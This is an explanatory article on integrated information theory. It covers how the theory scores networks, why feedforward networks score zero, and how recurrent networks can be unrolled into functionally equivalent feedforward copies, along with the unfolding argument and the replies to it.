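# Functionally equivalent networks that integrated information theory classes differently

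## How integrated information theory scores a network

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. It identifies an experience with the way the parts of a physical system constrain one another. The theory includes a calculation that should in principle determine whether any system in a given state is conscious, to what degree and in what way. The calculation does not use the system's outward behavior, so two networks that give the same answers to the same inputs can receive different scores, and one of them can score zero. Supporters of IIT use such pairs to illustrate the theory, while critics cite them as reasons to reject it.

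In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the version of the theory now in general use. They start from experience rather than from the brain. They consider the existence of experience beyond doubt and hold that every conceivable experience has five further properties. They call these claims axioms and match each with a postulate, a condition on the physical system that supports the experience.

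| Axiom: experience... | Postulate: the physical system... |
|---|---|
| exists | has units that can undergo and produce effects |
| is intrinsic (it exists for itself) | has these effects within itself |
| is specific (it is this one) | picks out, by its present state, one particular cause and one particular effect |
| is unitary (it is one whole) | does so as a whole, so that every cut into parts weakens it |
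| is definite (it has these contents and no others) | consists of one definite set of units |
| has structure | contains subsets of units with causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from the left column to the right as an inference to a good explanation rather than a deduction, and they leave open whether the axioms and their physical counterparts are the right ones. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who work outside Tononi's group, add in *Integrated information theory* that the fifth axiom, unlike the others, is not obvious from introspection, though they find it a reasonable assumption. The fifth axiom matters for what follows because the rule for drawing the border of a conscious system depends on it.

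### The table of transitions

The only input to the calculation is a table of transition probabilities. IIT treats a system as a set of units that all update together in discrete steps. Each unit has a few possible states, ON and OFF in the simplest case. For every state of the whole system, the table lists the probability of every possible next state. A system of *n* binary units has 2ⁿ states.

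To fill in the transition probability matrix, an experimenter would put the system into each state in turn, including states it never reaches when left alone, and record what follows. The calculation treats all starting states as equally likely. It has no separate inputs for what the units are made of or for the system's history.

Two small networks serve as examples. In the copying pair, units A and B each take on the other's previous state. In the one-way pair, B still copies A, but A takes its state from an outside source that stays ON. Every transition has probability 1, so the tables are short enough to give in full, with 1 for ON, 0 for OFF, and A's state listed first.

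| State now | Next state, copying pair | Next state, one-way pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 10 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

### From the table to a score

The analysis starts with a set of units, called the candidate, in a particular state. In the copying pair, for example, the candidate can be both units, with both ON. In a larger network, it can be any subset of the units. The units left out are background. Their state affects how the candidate behaves, but they contribute nothing to its score.

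Next comes a search for the candidate's effect, and for its cause. For each possible next state s′, given the present state s, one computes the intrinsic information:

p(s′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

Here p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over all starting states. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability of s′ above chance. The factor in front, which IIT calls selectivity, measures how concentrated the system's influence is on that state. The candidate's effect is the state with the highest intrinsic information. For the copying pair in state 11, the next state is 11 with probability 1, compared with 1/4 by chance, so the intrinsic information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 *ibits*. An ibit is a bit weighted by a probability.

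Noise lowers the score because it reduces both factors in the formula. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the current system score, reports a value of 4 ibits for a network of four deterministic units. When one of the four follows its rule with probability 0.6, the value drops to 1.95 ibits.

Then comes the cut. A cut divides the units into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs, its outputs or both. To sever a link is to replace the sender's state, as far as the receiver is concerned, with a coin toss. On the effect side, the loss under a cut θ is

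φₑ(s, θ) = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p_θ(s′ | s) ]

where s′ is now the effect already found and p_θ is its probability once the cut is in place. If a cut makes the effect more probable, the loss counts as zero. A parallel formula covers the cause. Its weight is the probability that the present state came from that cause, and its ratio compares how probable the cause makes the present state before and after the cut. The smaller of the two losses is the loss for that cut, since IIT requires a system to have both causes and effects within itself.

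If the cut severs only the link from A to B in the copying pair, A still copies B and turns ON for certain, but B now turns ON with probability 1/2. The probability of state 11 falls from 1 to 1/2, so the loss is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. If the cut severs both links, each unit independently turns ON with probability 1/2, so the probability of 11 falls to 1/4 and the loss is 2 ibits. The losses are the same on the cause side.

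### The cut that matters least

A candidate's score is its loss under the cut that matters least, on the reasoning that a thing cannot be more unified than it is at its weakest point. IIT 4.0 ranks cuts by relative loss, which is the loss divided by the largest loss that a cut of that shape could cause in any network of the same size. The copying pair therefore need not score 1, even though severing one link causes a smaller loss than severing two.

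Marshall and colleagues proved that this largest loss equals the number of possible connections that the cut severs, including any the network lacks. This is because each severed input can at most halve the probability of the receiving unit's next state, and each halving is a loss of one ibit. Splitting four units into two pairs severs four possible connections in one direction and eight in both, while splitting off a single unit severs three or six. Without dividing by this maximum, cuts that split off one unit would have an advantage simply because they sever fewer connections, and a weakly connected boundary between two halves of a network could be missed.

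For the copying pair, the relative losses of 1/1 and 2/2 are tied. Albantakis and colleagues settle ties between cuts by choosing the one with the larger undivided loss, so the pair has a *system integrated information* (φs) of 2 ibits. They justify this rule by their principle of maximal existence, the principle that, among candidates for the same role, what exists is what exists the most. The rule is a convention, and the opposite one would halve the score. The same kind of tie arises in their example of six units in a ring, each copying its neighbour with a little noise, for which they report a φs of 1.74 ibits.

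A network scores low if its parts are only weakly connected to each other, however active those parts are. Marshall and colleagues built one from two strongly linked pairs with weak links between them. Its φs was 21 per cent of its intrinsic information, compared with 48 per cent for an evenly connected network of the same size.

### Borders and totals

The same units belong to many overlapping candidate systems, and under IIT's rule of *exclusion* only the candidate with the highest φs is conscious. IIT calls that candidate a *complex*. In the three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues use to introduce the procedure, φs is 0.13 for the whole network, 0.17 for one pair within it, and 0.04 for one member of that pair on its own. The pair is therefore the complex, and IIT attributes no experience to the whole network even though its φs is also positive.

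The search then continues among the remaining units. In the paper by Marshall and colleagues, this process divides an eight-unit network into a single unit with a strong link to itself (0.49), a group of five (0.12) and a noisy pair (0.06). If overlapping candidates tie for the highest value, none of them becomes a complex and the next best unique candidate takes their place.

After fixing the border of the complex, IIT 4.0 determines how much experience there is and of what kind. For every subset of units in the complex, it identifies the cause and effect that the subset specifies within the complex. If these pass a test by cutting and agree with the cause and effect of the complex as a whole, the subset contributes a *distinction*. Distinctions form a *relation* when their causes or effects fall on the same units in the same states. A single distinction can also form a relation with itself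 if its cause and effect overlap. Each distinction and relation has a value in ibits, and the sum of these values is the *structure integrated information*, Φ. According to IIT, the structure made up of these distinctions and relations is the experience, and Φ is its quantity.

In the copying pair, unit A has a cause (the previous state of B) and an effect (the next state of B), and this distinction is worth 1 ibit. Unit B contributes another distinction worth 1 ibit. A and B together add no third distinction, because separating the two copying rules loses nothing. Within each distinction, the cause and the effect fall on the same unit in the same state, so each distinction also adds a relation worth 1 ibit. Φ is the sum of the distinctions and relations, which is 4 ibits, whereas φs was 2.

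The two quantities can differ greatly. The noisy ring of six units has six distinctions and few relations, and its Φ is 7.65 ibits. Albantakis and colleagues compare it with a six-unit lattice that has varied connections. The lattice is also a single complex, but it has 27 of the 63 possible distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations, and a Φ of 11,452 ibits. The number of possible relations grows as a double exponential in the number of units, so Φ can be very large even in small networks.

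Albantakis and colleagues accept that they can carry out the full calculation only for idealised systems of a few units. In principle, it should also compare every way of grouping matter into units and time into steps, and select the one with the highest φs. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems, and point out that nobody has computed it for one. Researchers therefore have to infer what IIT implies about a brain or a computer from that system's architecture, using toy networks as a guide.

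### Why feedforward networks score zero

The one-way pair, again in state 11, stays in 11 with probability 1. Cutting the link from A to B lowers that probability to 1/2, so this cut causes a loss. Cutting in the other direction, from B to A, changes nothing because A does not depend on B. The probability stays at 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the loss is zero. No cut can produce a smaller loss, so φs is zero.

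The result depends on one-way cuts. A cut in both directions at once would always break the link from A to B, which would count as a loss and give the pair a positive score. Marshall and colleagues defend one-way cuts with this kind of case. They argue that a part that receives from the rest of a system but sends nothing back has no role in specifying the effect of the rest, so the two do not form one system. This argument relies on the intrinsicality postulate. Within the pair, B affects nothing except, at most, itself, although from outside it is plainly a working component.

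The argument extends to a *feedforward network* of any size, meaning one in which influence runs one way only. At least one unit in such a network sends nothing to the others. If that unit forms one part and the rest form the other, cutting the connections from the first part to the second changes nothing, because there are none, so φs is zero. This holds however difficult the network's task is. More generally, φs is zero unless every unit can reach every other by following the links, a property called strong connectivity. A *recurrent network*, one with at least one loop of influence between units, can have a positive score, but the loop guarantees this at most for the units on it. If another unit only sends to the loop or only receives from it, the score of the whole network is zero.

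A chain of units with self-links (links from a unit to itself) still has a φs of zero as a whole, because cuts run between parts and leave self-links intact. But each unit in the chain can be a complex on its own. A feedforward network without self-links contains no complex, because every group of two or more units is also feedforward and no single unit affects itself.

Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a purely feedforward system cannot be conscious, whatever its behaviour. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) had already called feedforward equivalents of conscious systems true "zombies", philosophers' term for imaginary beings that act like people but feel nothing.

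### What it means for two networks to do the same thing

Whether such a zombie matches its conscious counterpart depends on how strict the match must be. For example, a lamp might have a push button that turns it on at the first press, after which it stays on.

The weakest standard for functional equivalence requires only that two devices respond the same way to a single input, such as a lamp lighting when a button is pressed. A lamp that stays lit after the button is released and one that shines only while the button is held down both meet this standard, so it is of very little use for comparing devices with memory.

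A stricter standard requires the same response to every sequence of inputs up to a fixed length. Suppose the button feeds a chain of ten units, each copying the one before it, and the lamp shines whenever any unit in the chain is ON. For ten steps, this device responds exactly as the original does. After that, the signal from a single press leaves the chain and the lamp goes out. The chain is a feedforward network without self-links, and its φs is zero. Postponing the failure would require more units.

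An even stricter standard requires the same response to input sequences of any length. For the lamp, this takes something that can hold a state indefinitely, such as a loop between units or a unit with a link to itself. A finite feedforward network without self-links can't do this, because it retains only a finite stretch of the past. The term *input-output equivalence* covers matches over both limited and unlimited time, so it is ambiguous without a stated length of time.

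The strictest form of equivalence is *transition equivalence*, in which two networks always respond alike and also pass through matching internal states in the same order. They differ only in their coding, that is, in which pattern of ON and OFF units stands for which internal state. Albantakis and colleagues built three small counters that are equivalent in this sense but have different values of Φ.

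Readers of the literature can easily miss the difference between a network that matches another's behaviour for a limited time and one that matches it indefinitely. Albantakis and colleagues write that a feedforward system can implement the behaviour of any discrete recurrent system, but they do not say for how long, or whether the units may have self-links. Both details affect how much an unconscious duplicate would prove. A duplicate that matches the original for only ten steps is a much weaker challenge to IIT, and a much weaker illustration of the theory, than one that matches it indefinitely.

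### Versions of the theory

The networks in this debate date from different years and were scored with different formulas. Tononi's original theory, IIT 1.0, dealt only with systems in a steady regime. IIT 2.0, from 2008, gave a system in a particular state a single number. *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) describes that number as the information a system generates in passing from one state to the next, beyond what its parts generate independently. The formula considered only causes, measuring how far the present state narrows down the possible past states. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

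Oizumi and colleagues published IIT 3.0 in 2014. They added effects alongside causes and used one-way cuts, on which the guaranteed zero for feedforward networks depends. They also changed what the cut acts on. In IIT 3.0, one first works out all of a system's "concepts", roughly what IIT 4.0 calls distinctions, and then measures how far the least damaging cut shifts the whole collection. Φ in this version is the size of that shift, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another.

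IIT 4.0 uses φs, which is computed before looking at distinctions, to set the border, and uses a separate measure, the sum Φ, for the quantity of experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the preprint of the 2023 paper, that the older Φ included only the distinctions that the weakest cut affected, whereas the new one includes all distinctions, as well as relations. A Φ from 2014 and a Φ from 2023 therefore measure different things, and there is no available way to convert one to the other.

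In October 2025, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi made a further change in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They argue that a system has power over itself only if its present state leaves alternatives open. If the next state is certain, they reason, there is no difference to be made from the system's own point of view. They measure the alternatives by −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the specified state, and cap φs at this value. A fully deterministic system therefore scores zero. A fully random system also scores zero, because it has no specific effect. The highest scores lie between these extremes. For example, a single unit that tends to keep its own state reaches its highest φs, 0.427, when it does so with probability 0.744.

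Replacing the 2023 formula with the 2025 one lowers the copying pair's φs from 2 ibits to 0 if copying is perfect, and from about 1.37 to about 0.30 if each unit copies correctly nine times out of ten. The change does not raise the φs of feedforward networks, because φs still cannot exceed the loss under the weakest cut. The published scores for the worked examples with perfect copying and for the three deterministic counters hold only under the 2023 version of IIT 4.0.

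## A recurrent network and its feedforward copy

The best-known pair of this kind comes from supporters of the theory, Oizumi and colleagues, in the paper that introduced IIT 3.0. One network is recurrent and strongly integrated, and it contains a complex in every state it can take. In the state shown in the paper, that complex has 17 concepts and a Φmax (IIT 3.0's name for the Φ of a complex) of 0.76. The other network has many more units and connections but no loops. Given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs as the recurrent network for at least four time steps. With nine possible inputs at each step, that makes 9⁴, or 6,561, input sequences.

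Like any feedforward network without self-links, the larger network contains no complex. Oizumi and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from input-output behaviour alone whether a system is conscious. Critics later used such pairs of networks to argue that IIT is either false or untestable. This is known as the unfolding argument and is covered in the next section.

### Turning a loop into layers

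Unrolling a recurrent network turns it into a feedforward one. If the recurrent network has *n* units and runs for *T* steps, the feedforward network has *T* layers, one per step, each containing a copy of all *n* units. Wherever one unit influences another a step later in the original, its copy in each layer influences the other unit's copy in the next layer. A unit's link to itself becomes a link from its copy in one layer to its copy in the next. Every link points forward, so the feedforward network has no loops.

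A single unit can illustrate this by tracking the parity of its inputs, so that it is ON whenever the number of ON inputs so far is odd. Its only memory is a connection to itself, which carries its previous state. At each step, the unit turns ON if either its previous state or the new input is ON, but not both, an operation called exclusive or (XOR).

Unrolling this unit for four steps takes four units, A to D, which all start OFF and receive the current input. A copies the input. B applies XOR to the input and A's previous state, C does the same with B's previous state, and D with C's. D supplies the output.

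| Step | Input | Original unit | A | B | C | D (output of the copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D agrees with the original for the first four steps, whatever the inputs. The first input reaches D at step 4 by way of A, B and C. At step 5 that input has left the network, so D gives the parity of only the last four inputs. Its response is wrong because the lost input was ON.

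The copy uses four units where the original uses one. Unrolling a network of *n* units for *T* steps takes up to *n* × *T* units, so the copy's size grows in proportion to how long it has to last. The copy has 16 possible states and the original has two, so the two networks are not transition equivalent, although they are input-output equivalent for four steps.

Oizumi and colleagues arrange the units slightly differently. They pass the state of each relevant unit down a chain with one node for every past step the network must retain. Units further along then combine the stored states. For the parity task, a chain of four units could hold the last four inputs, two XOR units could each combine a pair, and a third could combine their results, for a total of seven units. The answer then has to cross two extra layers, so it would arrive late if every layer ran at the speed of the original. Oizumi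 and colleagues avoid this delay by assuming that signals pass from the first layer to the second hidden layer faster than they travel in the recurrent network. The ladder of four units doesn't have this problem because the current input reaches every unit directly.

In either arrangement, the two networks match exactly only if their units are noise-free. When the original parity unit makes an error, the error stays in its state and reverses every later response until another error cancels it. In the ladder, each response comes through its own series of unit states (A at step 1, B at step 2 and so on), so a single error makes only one response wrong. The two networks are equally likely to be right at any given step, but their errors are distributed differently over time. A builder could remove this difference by treating the errors as an additional input that reaches all four units. The effect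 of noise matters for the 2025 revision of IIT by Mayner, Marshall and Tononi because fully deterministic systems score zero under that version, so only a noisy recurrent network can score higher than its feedforward copy.

### Copying a network and approximating a function

Discussions of such pairs often appeal to universal approximation rather than unrolling. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) start from the theorem, which Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989, that a feedforward network with enough units can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Schäfer and Zimmermann published a corresponding result for recurrent networks in 2006. Doerig and colleagues infer that every recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent, and they call this conversion unfolding. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) also describes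 the unfolding argument as based on the universal approximation theorem. Oizumi and colleagues mention approximation too before they present their pair, although they built the pair by unrolling.

The 1989 theorem concerns functions that turn a fixed list of numbers into another fixed list, without involving time. It guarantees that some network approximates such a function well enough, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build one. Unrolling does provide a way to build a network, and with noiseless units it produces an exact copy of known size, but the copy works only for a limited time.

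According to *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, continuous-time recurrent networks can approximate any dynamical system, meaning any system whose state changes over time by a rule. The proof covers units with smooth, bounded response curves, and the match holds for a subset of output units when the network has enough hidden units. Feedforward networks are also "universal", but their theorem is about static functions rather than behaviour over time. Together, the two theorems don't establish whether a feedforward network can replace a recurrent one indefinitely.

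The 1989 theorem can still apply to an experiment if one treats the whole sequence of stimuli as a single long input. A chain of units has to store the stimuli as they arrive, and a feedforward network can then compute the response from the stored list. But the chain handles the part of the task that involves time, and this approach can take far more units than necessary. The crudest way to compute parity from a stored list uses one unit for every pattern with an odd number of ONs, and a final unit that turns ON if any of these does. For four steps, this takes 4 storage units, 8 pattern units and 1 output unit. For twenty steps, it takes 524,288 pattern units, while the ladder needs twenty units in all.

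Doerig and colleagues also give a practical example. In 2013 one research group trained a purely feedforward network to play Atari video games at a superhuman level, and in 2015 another did the same with a recurrent network. Doerig and colleagues describe such systems as empirically identical to a close approximation. This overstates the similarity, because two networks can earn similar scores while making different moves. The feedforward network also relied on stored past input, since it received the last four frames of the game at each moment. The example shows that both designs can do well at the same task, but it does not provide two networks that behave the same way, whereas unrolling does.

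### How far back a loop-free network can reach

The parity copy fails at step 5 because of a limit shared by all feedforward networks. In a network without loops or self-links, a signal moves one link per step and never returns to a unit it has left. If the longest path from input to output has *d* links, an input can affect the output for at most *d* steps. Once the starting state has also stopped affecting the output, two input histories that agree over the last *d* steps must produce the same response.

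A feedforward network that responds only to the last *d* inputs cannot track the parity of the whole input history. Take two histories that agree over the last *d* steps and differ in one earlier input. The correct responses are opposite, but the network gives the same response to both, so it is wrong about one of them. If the inputs are random, the parity of the earlier inputs is equally likely to be odd or even, and the network is right half the time. Rearranging the units or training the network would not help.

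This limit matters more for some tasks than others. If a unit's response to an input halves at every step, an input from ten steps back has less than a thousandth of its original effect, so a loop-free copy with a window of ten steps can approximate the unit indefinitely. The limit matters for memories that do not fade, such as parity or the lamp that stays lit after one press. Whether a unit needs a copy also depends on whether the definition of "feedforward" allows self-links. If it does, the parity unit is already feedforward and needs no copy, because it has no loop through other units.

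Two supporters of IIT, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, state the limit in their 2014 preprint *Consciousness*, where the feedforward network approximates the recurrent one "for computations bounded by a maximal time-step". Doerig and colleagues omit this condition from their premise that for any recurrent system, some feedforward systems have the same input-output function. If the premise covers unlimited time and networks without self-links, it is false, and the parity unit is a counterexample. But every experiment ends, and exact unrolling is enough to satisfy the premise for an experiment of known length.

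Doerig and colleagues sketch a copy of this limited kind for global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to many specialised processes. In their loop-free version of the workspace, each layer copies its contents to the next, and other processes can read them at any layer. This network has the same structure as the chains of Oizumi and colleagues, and it holds information only until the last layer.

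A feedforward copy of a human brain would need an enormous number of units. Tononi and Koch (2015), in the published version of *Consciousness*, put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at 86 billion. Suppose, very roughly, that one unit could represent each cell and each step lasted a millisecond. A copy for an hour-long experiment would then need about 3 × 10¹⁷ units, and a copy for a life of eighty years about 2 × 10²³. The shorter copy would not need layers for the person's earlier life, because its builder could set every layer to the state of the brain at the start of the session.

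The millisecond step is an assumption, and shorter steps would require more layers. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, consider discrete time to be the core of the dispute. They point out that unfolding adds layers in space, while both networks still receive an input at one moment and give an output at a later one. The networks therefore get from input to output in different ways but with the same timing. If the timing of brain activity is continuous and its fine detail affects behaviour, a copy that works in steps is again an approximation, though shorter steps would improve it.

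### Usher's objection

In *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness* (2021), the psychologist Marius Usher denies that the two kinds of network are equivalent in any robust sense, and argues that the universal approximation theorem does not support such an equivalence. The equivalence may hold only for static functions between an input layer and an output layer, and fail for patterns over time and for the way a network reacts to structural perturbation. Usher adds that the equivalence is unlikely even as a conjecture, given findings in cognitive neuroscience. Consciousness goes with flexible control of behaviour, which in Usher's view requires interacting top-down and bottom-up processes.

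The point about static functions is a correct criticism of the theorem, but it does not count against unrolling, which reproduces a pattern over time exactly until the layers run out. The parity copy matched every response in the sequence, in order and without delay. The evidence about top-down processes shows how brains achieve flexible control, but not that a layered copy would fail to produce the same behaviour over an hour.

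The equivalence of the two networks is harder to defend when they are perturbed. If an experimenter reverses the state of the original parity unit once, at step 2, every later response is wrong. If the experimenter instead reverses unit B of the copy at step 2, the error moves to C at step 3 and to D at step 4, then disappears, so only one response is wrong. Permanent damage also affects the networks differently. The original merely repeats the current input if its self-link is cut, while the copy still gives the parity of the last three inputs if the link from A to B is cut.

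Doerig and colleagues count electrical and magnetic stimulation of the brain as part of the input. If so, a builder could also make the copy match the effects of stimulation, by adding an input that reverses all four units at once whenever the experimenter would have reversed those of the original. The builder would have to know in advance which interventions to provide for, and the extra input would have to reach every layer. A researcher who directly disturbed one unit in each network would still see a difference. The two networks are therefore equivalent only under perturbations chosen beforehand.

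Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, also describes the match as limited. Networks with identical input-output functions agree on a test that probes only a subset of the states a system could be in, while IIT's calculation uses all of them.

In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) still reject the premise that any recurrent network has a behaviourally equivalent feedforward one. But they direct most of their criticism at the unfolding argument's philosophical premises, partly because its defenders can replace the feedforward copy with a computer simulation of the brain. They also note that Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up each of its replies in a vast stored table, can handle only a finite number of possible inputs. An unrolled network has a similar limit.

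### Connections that change

The networks described so far have fixed connections, whereas those in a brain change with use. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, a 2025 preprint published in revised form in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in June 2026, argues that this breaks the equivalence, because no static feedforward network can capture the behaviour of a recurrent network whose connection weights change rapidly. The proofs draw on the recurrent network's dynamics, its dependence on its history, the information it carries, its stability under perturbation, the growth of its complexity and limits on resources.

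Whether a plastic network counts as "static" depends on how the term is defined. Mathematically, a weight that changes with experience is another variable whose next value follows from the network's present state and input. One can therefore describe a plastic network as a larger network with fixed rules, in which some of the variables are connection strengths, and unroll it like any other network.

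A simple plastic device shows this. Suppose a unit responds to a press through a link that stops working after its first use, so the unit responds only once. A copy that matches this device for four steps needs four units with fixed connections. Three of them form a ladder that records whether the link would still be working, and all three start ON. The first turns OFF when a press arrives. Each of the other two turns OFF when a press arrives or when the unit before it was OFF one step earlier. The fourth unit responds to a press only if the last unit in the ladder was ON at the previous step. For four steps the copy, like the original, responds only to the first press. By step 5 the ladder no longer records a press from step 1, so the copy may respond a second time.

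The same failure occurs at the same step in the parity example, where nothing was plastic. If a static network is not allowed to store past inputs, it cannot copy the parity unit either, so plasticity is not the obstacle. If it is allowed to store them, a large enough copy can reproduce a plastic network for any finite time, including a lifetime. Weights with unlimited precision would not change this in principle. A copy made of equally precise units could store the weights exactly, and one made of ON/OFF units could approximate them, with more units giving more accuracy.

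Plasticity does make the unrolled copy larger. A recurrent network uses the same link at every step, so one adjustment to it affects everything afterwards. An unrolled copy contains that link once per layer, and each layer has to receive the adjusted value from the one before. If every cell in the earlier estimate had a thousand adjustable links, and each link's strength took ten ON/OFF units to record, every layer would grow about ten-thousandfold, even before counting the units that compute the adjustments. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* describes related work on when it matters that a recurrent network shares its weights across time steps, compared with a deep feedforward network whose layers have separate weights.

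The arguments from resource limits and growing complexity are therefore reasons to doubt that anyone could build such a copy, but they do little to weaken the unfolding argument, which requires only that the copy be possible in principle. The published version of the paper concludes only that the unfolding argument leaves researchers free to investigate whether consciousness requires plasticity or recurrence. It also presents plasticity as a case of "lenient dependency", a looser tie between behaviour and internal processes that a later section explains.

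### Why evolution would favour loops

Oizumi and colleagues argue that unconscious duplicates of animals are not common in nature because a feedforward copy needs more units and wiring to perform the same functions, which gives integrated networks an evident evolutionary advantage. They also list speed, memory, sensitivity to context and rapid, flexible learning among the benefits of integration. An integrated network can also act on its own internal states and goals, whereas the momentary input to a feedforward network determines the state of every unit in it. The 2014 preprint of *Consciousness* therefore treats behaviour as a good basis for a first guess about consciousness in people and other products of natural selection.

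Computer experiments give this some support. Albantakis reviews studies in which simple simulated agents with small neural networks evolved over many generations. Integrated information rose when selection acted under biological constraints in sufficiently complex environments. In the parity example, the saving is fourfold after four steps and keeps growing.

Doerig and colleagues agree that recurrent networks are generally more economical, but draw the opposite conclusion. In their view, brains are recurrent because their processing has to fit inside a skull, and integrated information accompanies consciousness in humans because it accompanies efficient processing. They note that image recognition is an exception, since feedforward networks do it more efficiently than recurrent ones. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) adds the objection that none of IIT's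 axioms or postulates refers to efficiency, so a supporter who appeals to efficiency has to add it as a separate assumption.

That criticism works against anyone who infers that the copy is unconscious because it is wasteful. Oizumi and colleagues instead use the wastefulness to explain why an evolved animal that behaves as if it were conscious probably has a recurrent brain. Doerig and colleagues can accept this explanation too, so it doesn't favor either side's account of consciousness. It also applies only where a copy without loops would need more units, which is not true of every pair, as the three counters with the same state transitions will show.

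## The unfolding argument and the replies to it

Oizumi and colleagues draw only a limited conclusion from their pair of networks, that behaviour alone does not reveal whether a system is conscious. Doerig and colleagues make the much more damaging argument that because such pairs can exist, no experiment could support IIT. Their argument covers every *causal structure theory*, meaning any theory on which a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way, whatever the system does as a whole.

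### Four premises and a dilemma

Experiments on consciousness usually compare trials in which a person was conscious of something with trials in which they were not. In a masking experiment, for example, an arrow flashes on a screen and a second arrow follows it. When the gap between them is long, people see both. When it is very short, they see only the second, although the first still speeds up their response if it points the same way. To find the brain activity that accompanies seeing the first arrow, researchers have to know on which trials people saw it, and they learn this from people's reports.

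Doerig and colleagues start from this practice and set out four premises:

- Science relies on physical measurements, and in this field the measurements rest on people's reports of their experience.
- For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse also holds.
- No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
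- Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

Reports include button presses and any other measure that researchers know correlates reliably with what people say. The premise about copies holds for an experiment of known length, which is enough for the argument. The premise about experiments would still let researchers tell the two systems apart by looking inside them, but the ban on brain activity as a starting point rules this out. Looking inside shows which network has loops, but researchers can infer from this which network is conscious only if they already know that consciousness requires loops.

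Suppose a feedforward copy of a person takes part in the masking experiment. On every trial it responds as the person would have done, and sometimes it reports having seen the first arrow. If a supporter of IIT accepts that the copy is conscious on those trials, then consciousness does not require integrated information, and IIT is false. If the supporter insists that the copy is never conscious, IIT can still be true, but no experimental result could support that claim, because the copy and the person produce the same results. Doerig and colleagues argue that the only remaining reason to believe it is a prior belief in IIT, which makes the defence circular. They conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science.

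Any causal structure theory, including every version of IIT, could defend itself in this circular way. Doerig and colleagues point out that the axioms do not determine a single formula, and that different practical measures of integrated information give very different results. They write that if no experiment can distinguish between the candidates, there will be as many kinds of "consciousness" as there are theories.

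They also use the pairs to argue that a feedforward network could show all the outward signs of a waking person, and a recurrent network with a high Φ could show all those of a sleeping one. They infer that Φ is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain any experimental result about consciousness, and that higher values in waking people than in sleeping people therefore do not support IIT. This inference goes further than the premises allow. If Φ rises and falls with reports in people, the possibility of a device in which it would not do so limits how far anyone can generalise that finding, but does not refute it.

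Jake Hanson and Sara Walker accept the wider conclusion in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020). They add that it undermines the search for neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies particular experiences, as a way to validate theories of this type. Doerig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a more cautious programme, in which researchers look only for regular links between brain states and first-person reports, without trying to explain consciousness. They argue that infinitely many systems with different wiring would give the same reports, so researchers cannot use the reports to identify which kind of wiring matters.

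### The auditory implant

A feedforward copy of an entire brain is far beyond what anyone could build, but Doerig and colleagues also describe a smaller case. A surgeon replaces the recurrent network that processes sound in a person's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to incoming trains of nerve impulses with the same output as the old tissue, so the rest of the brain receives exactly what it would have received before. The person still talks about the drizzle of the rain, understands speech, and scores the same on every test of which sounds people consciously hear. A causal structure theorist can either grant that the person still has conscious hearing, in which case the wiring of the old tissue was not essential to it, or deny this, in which case no test can confirm the denial.

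The person could not settle the question by introspection either. The parts of the brain that would judge that something has changed receive the same signals as before, so they form the same judgements. Anyone who volunteered for the operation to find out would report that their hearing was normal, whether or not it was.

Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that the sound-processing system may not be isolated enough for a surgeon to replace it as a single unit. They reply that the argument works equally well if one replaces the whole brain, or only the smallest part that is relevant under a given theory.

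The example is less clear-cut for IIT than they suggest. Auditory areas both send signals to the rest of the brain and receive signals from it. An implant that takes over both kinds of connection has no loops inside it, but it is part of loops that run through the rest of the brain. IIT therefore does not guarantee that the combined system scores zero, and parts of the implant could even belong to the person's complex. IIT would still imply some change in experience, because the complex would have different units with different connections, and the person's reports would not reflect that change. But under IIT, only replacing the whole brain is certain to produce normal reports with no experience at all.

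### How the argument differs from the zombie argument

A philosophical zombie shouts and pulls its hand away when it touches a hot stove, but feels no pain. Some philosophers argue that if such a being is possible, no account of what the brain does can explain why people feel anything.

Doerig and colleagues distinguish their argument from the zombie argument in two ways. The zombie argument counts against all physical explanations of consciousness, including functional ones, whereas unfolding changes only a network's wiring, not its function. They therefore think their argument favours functional theories. They also say that a critic can deny that zombies are possible, whereas the existence of feedforward copies is a matter of mathematics.

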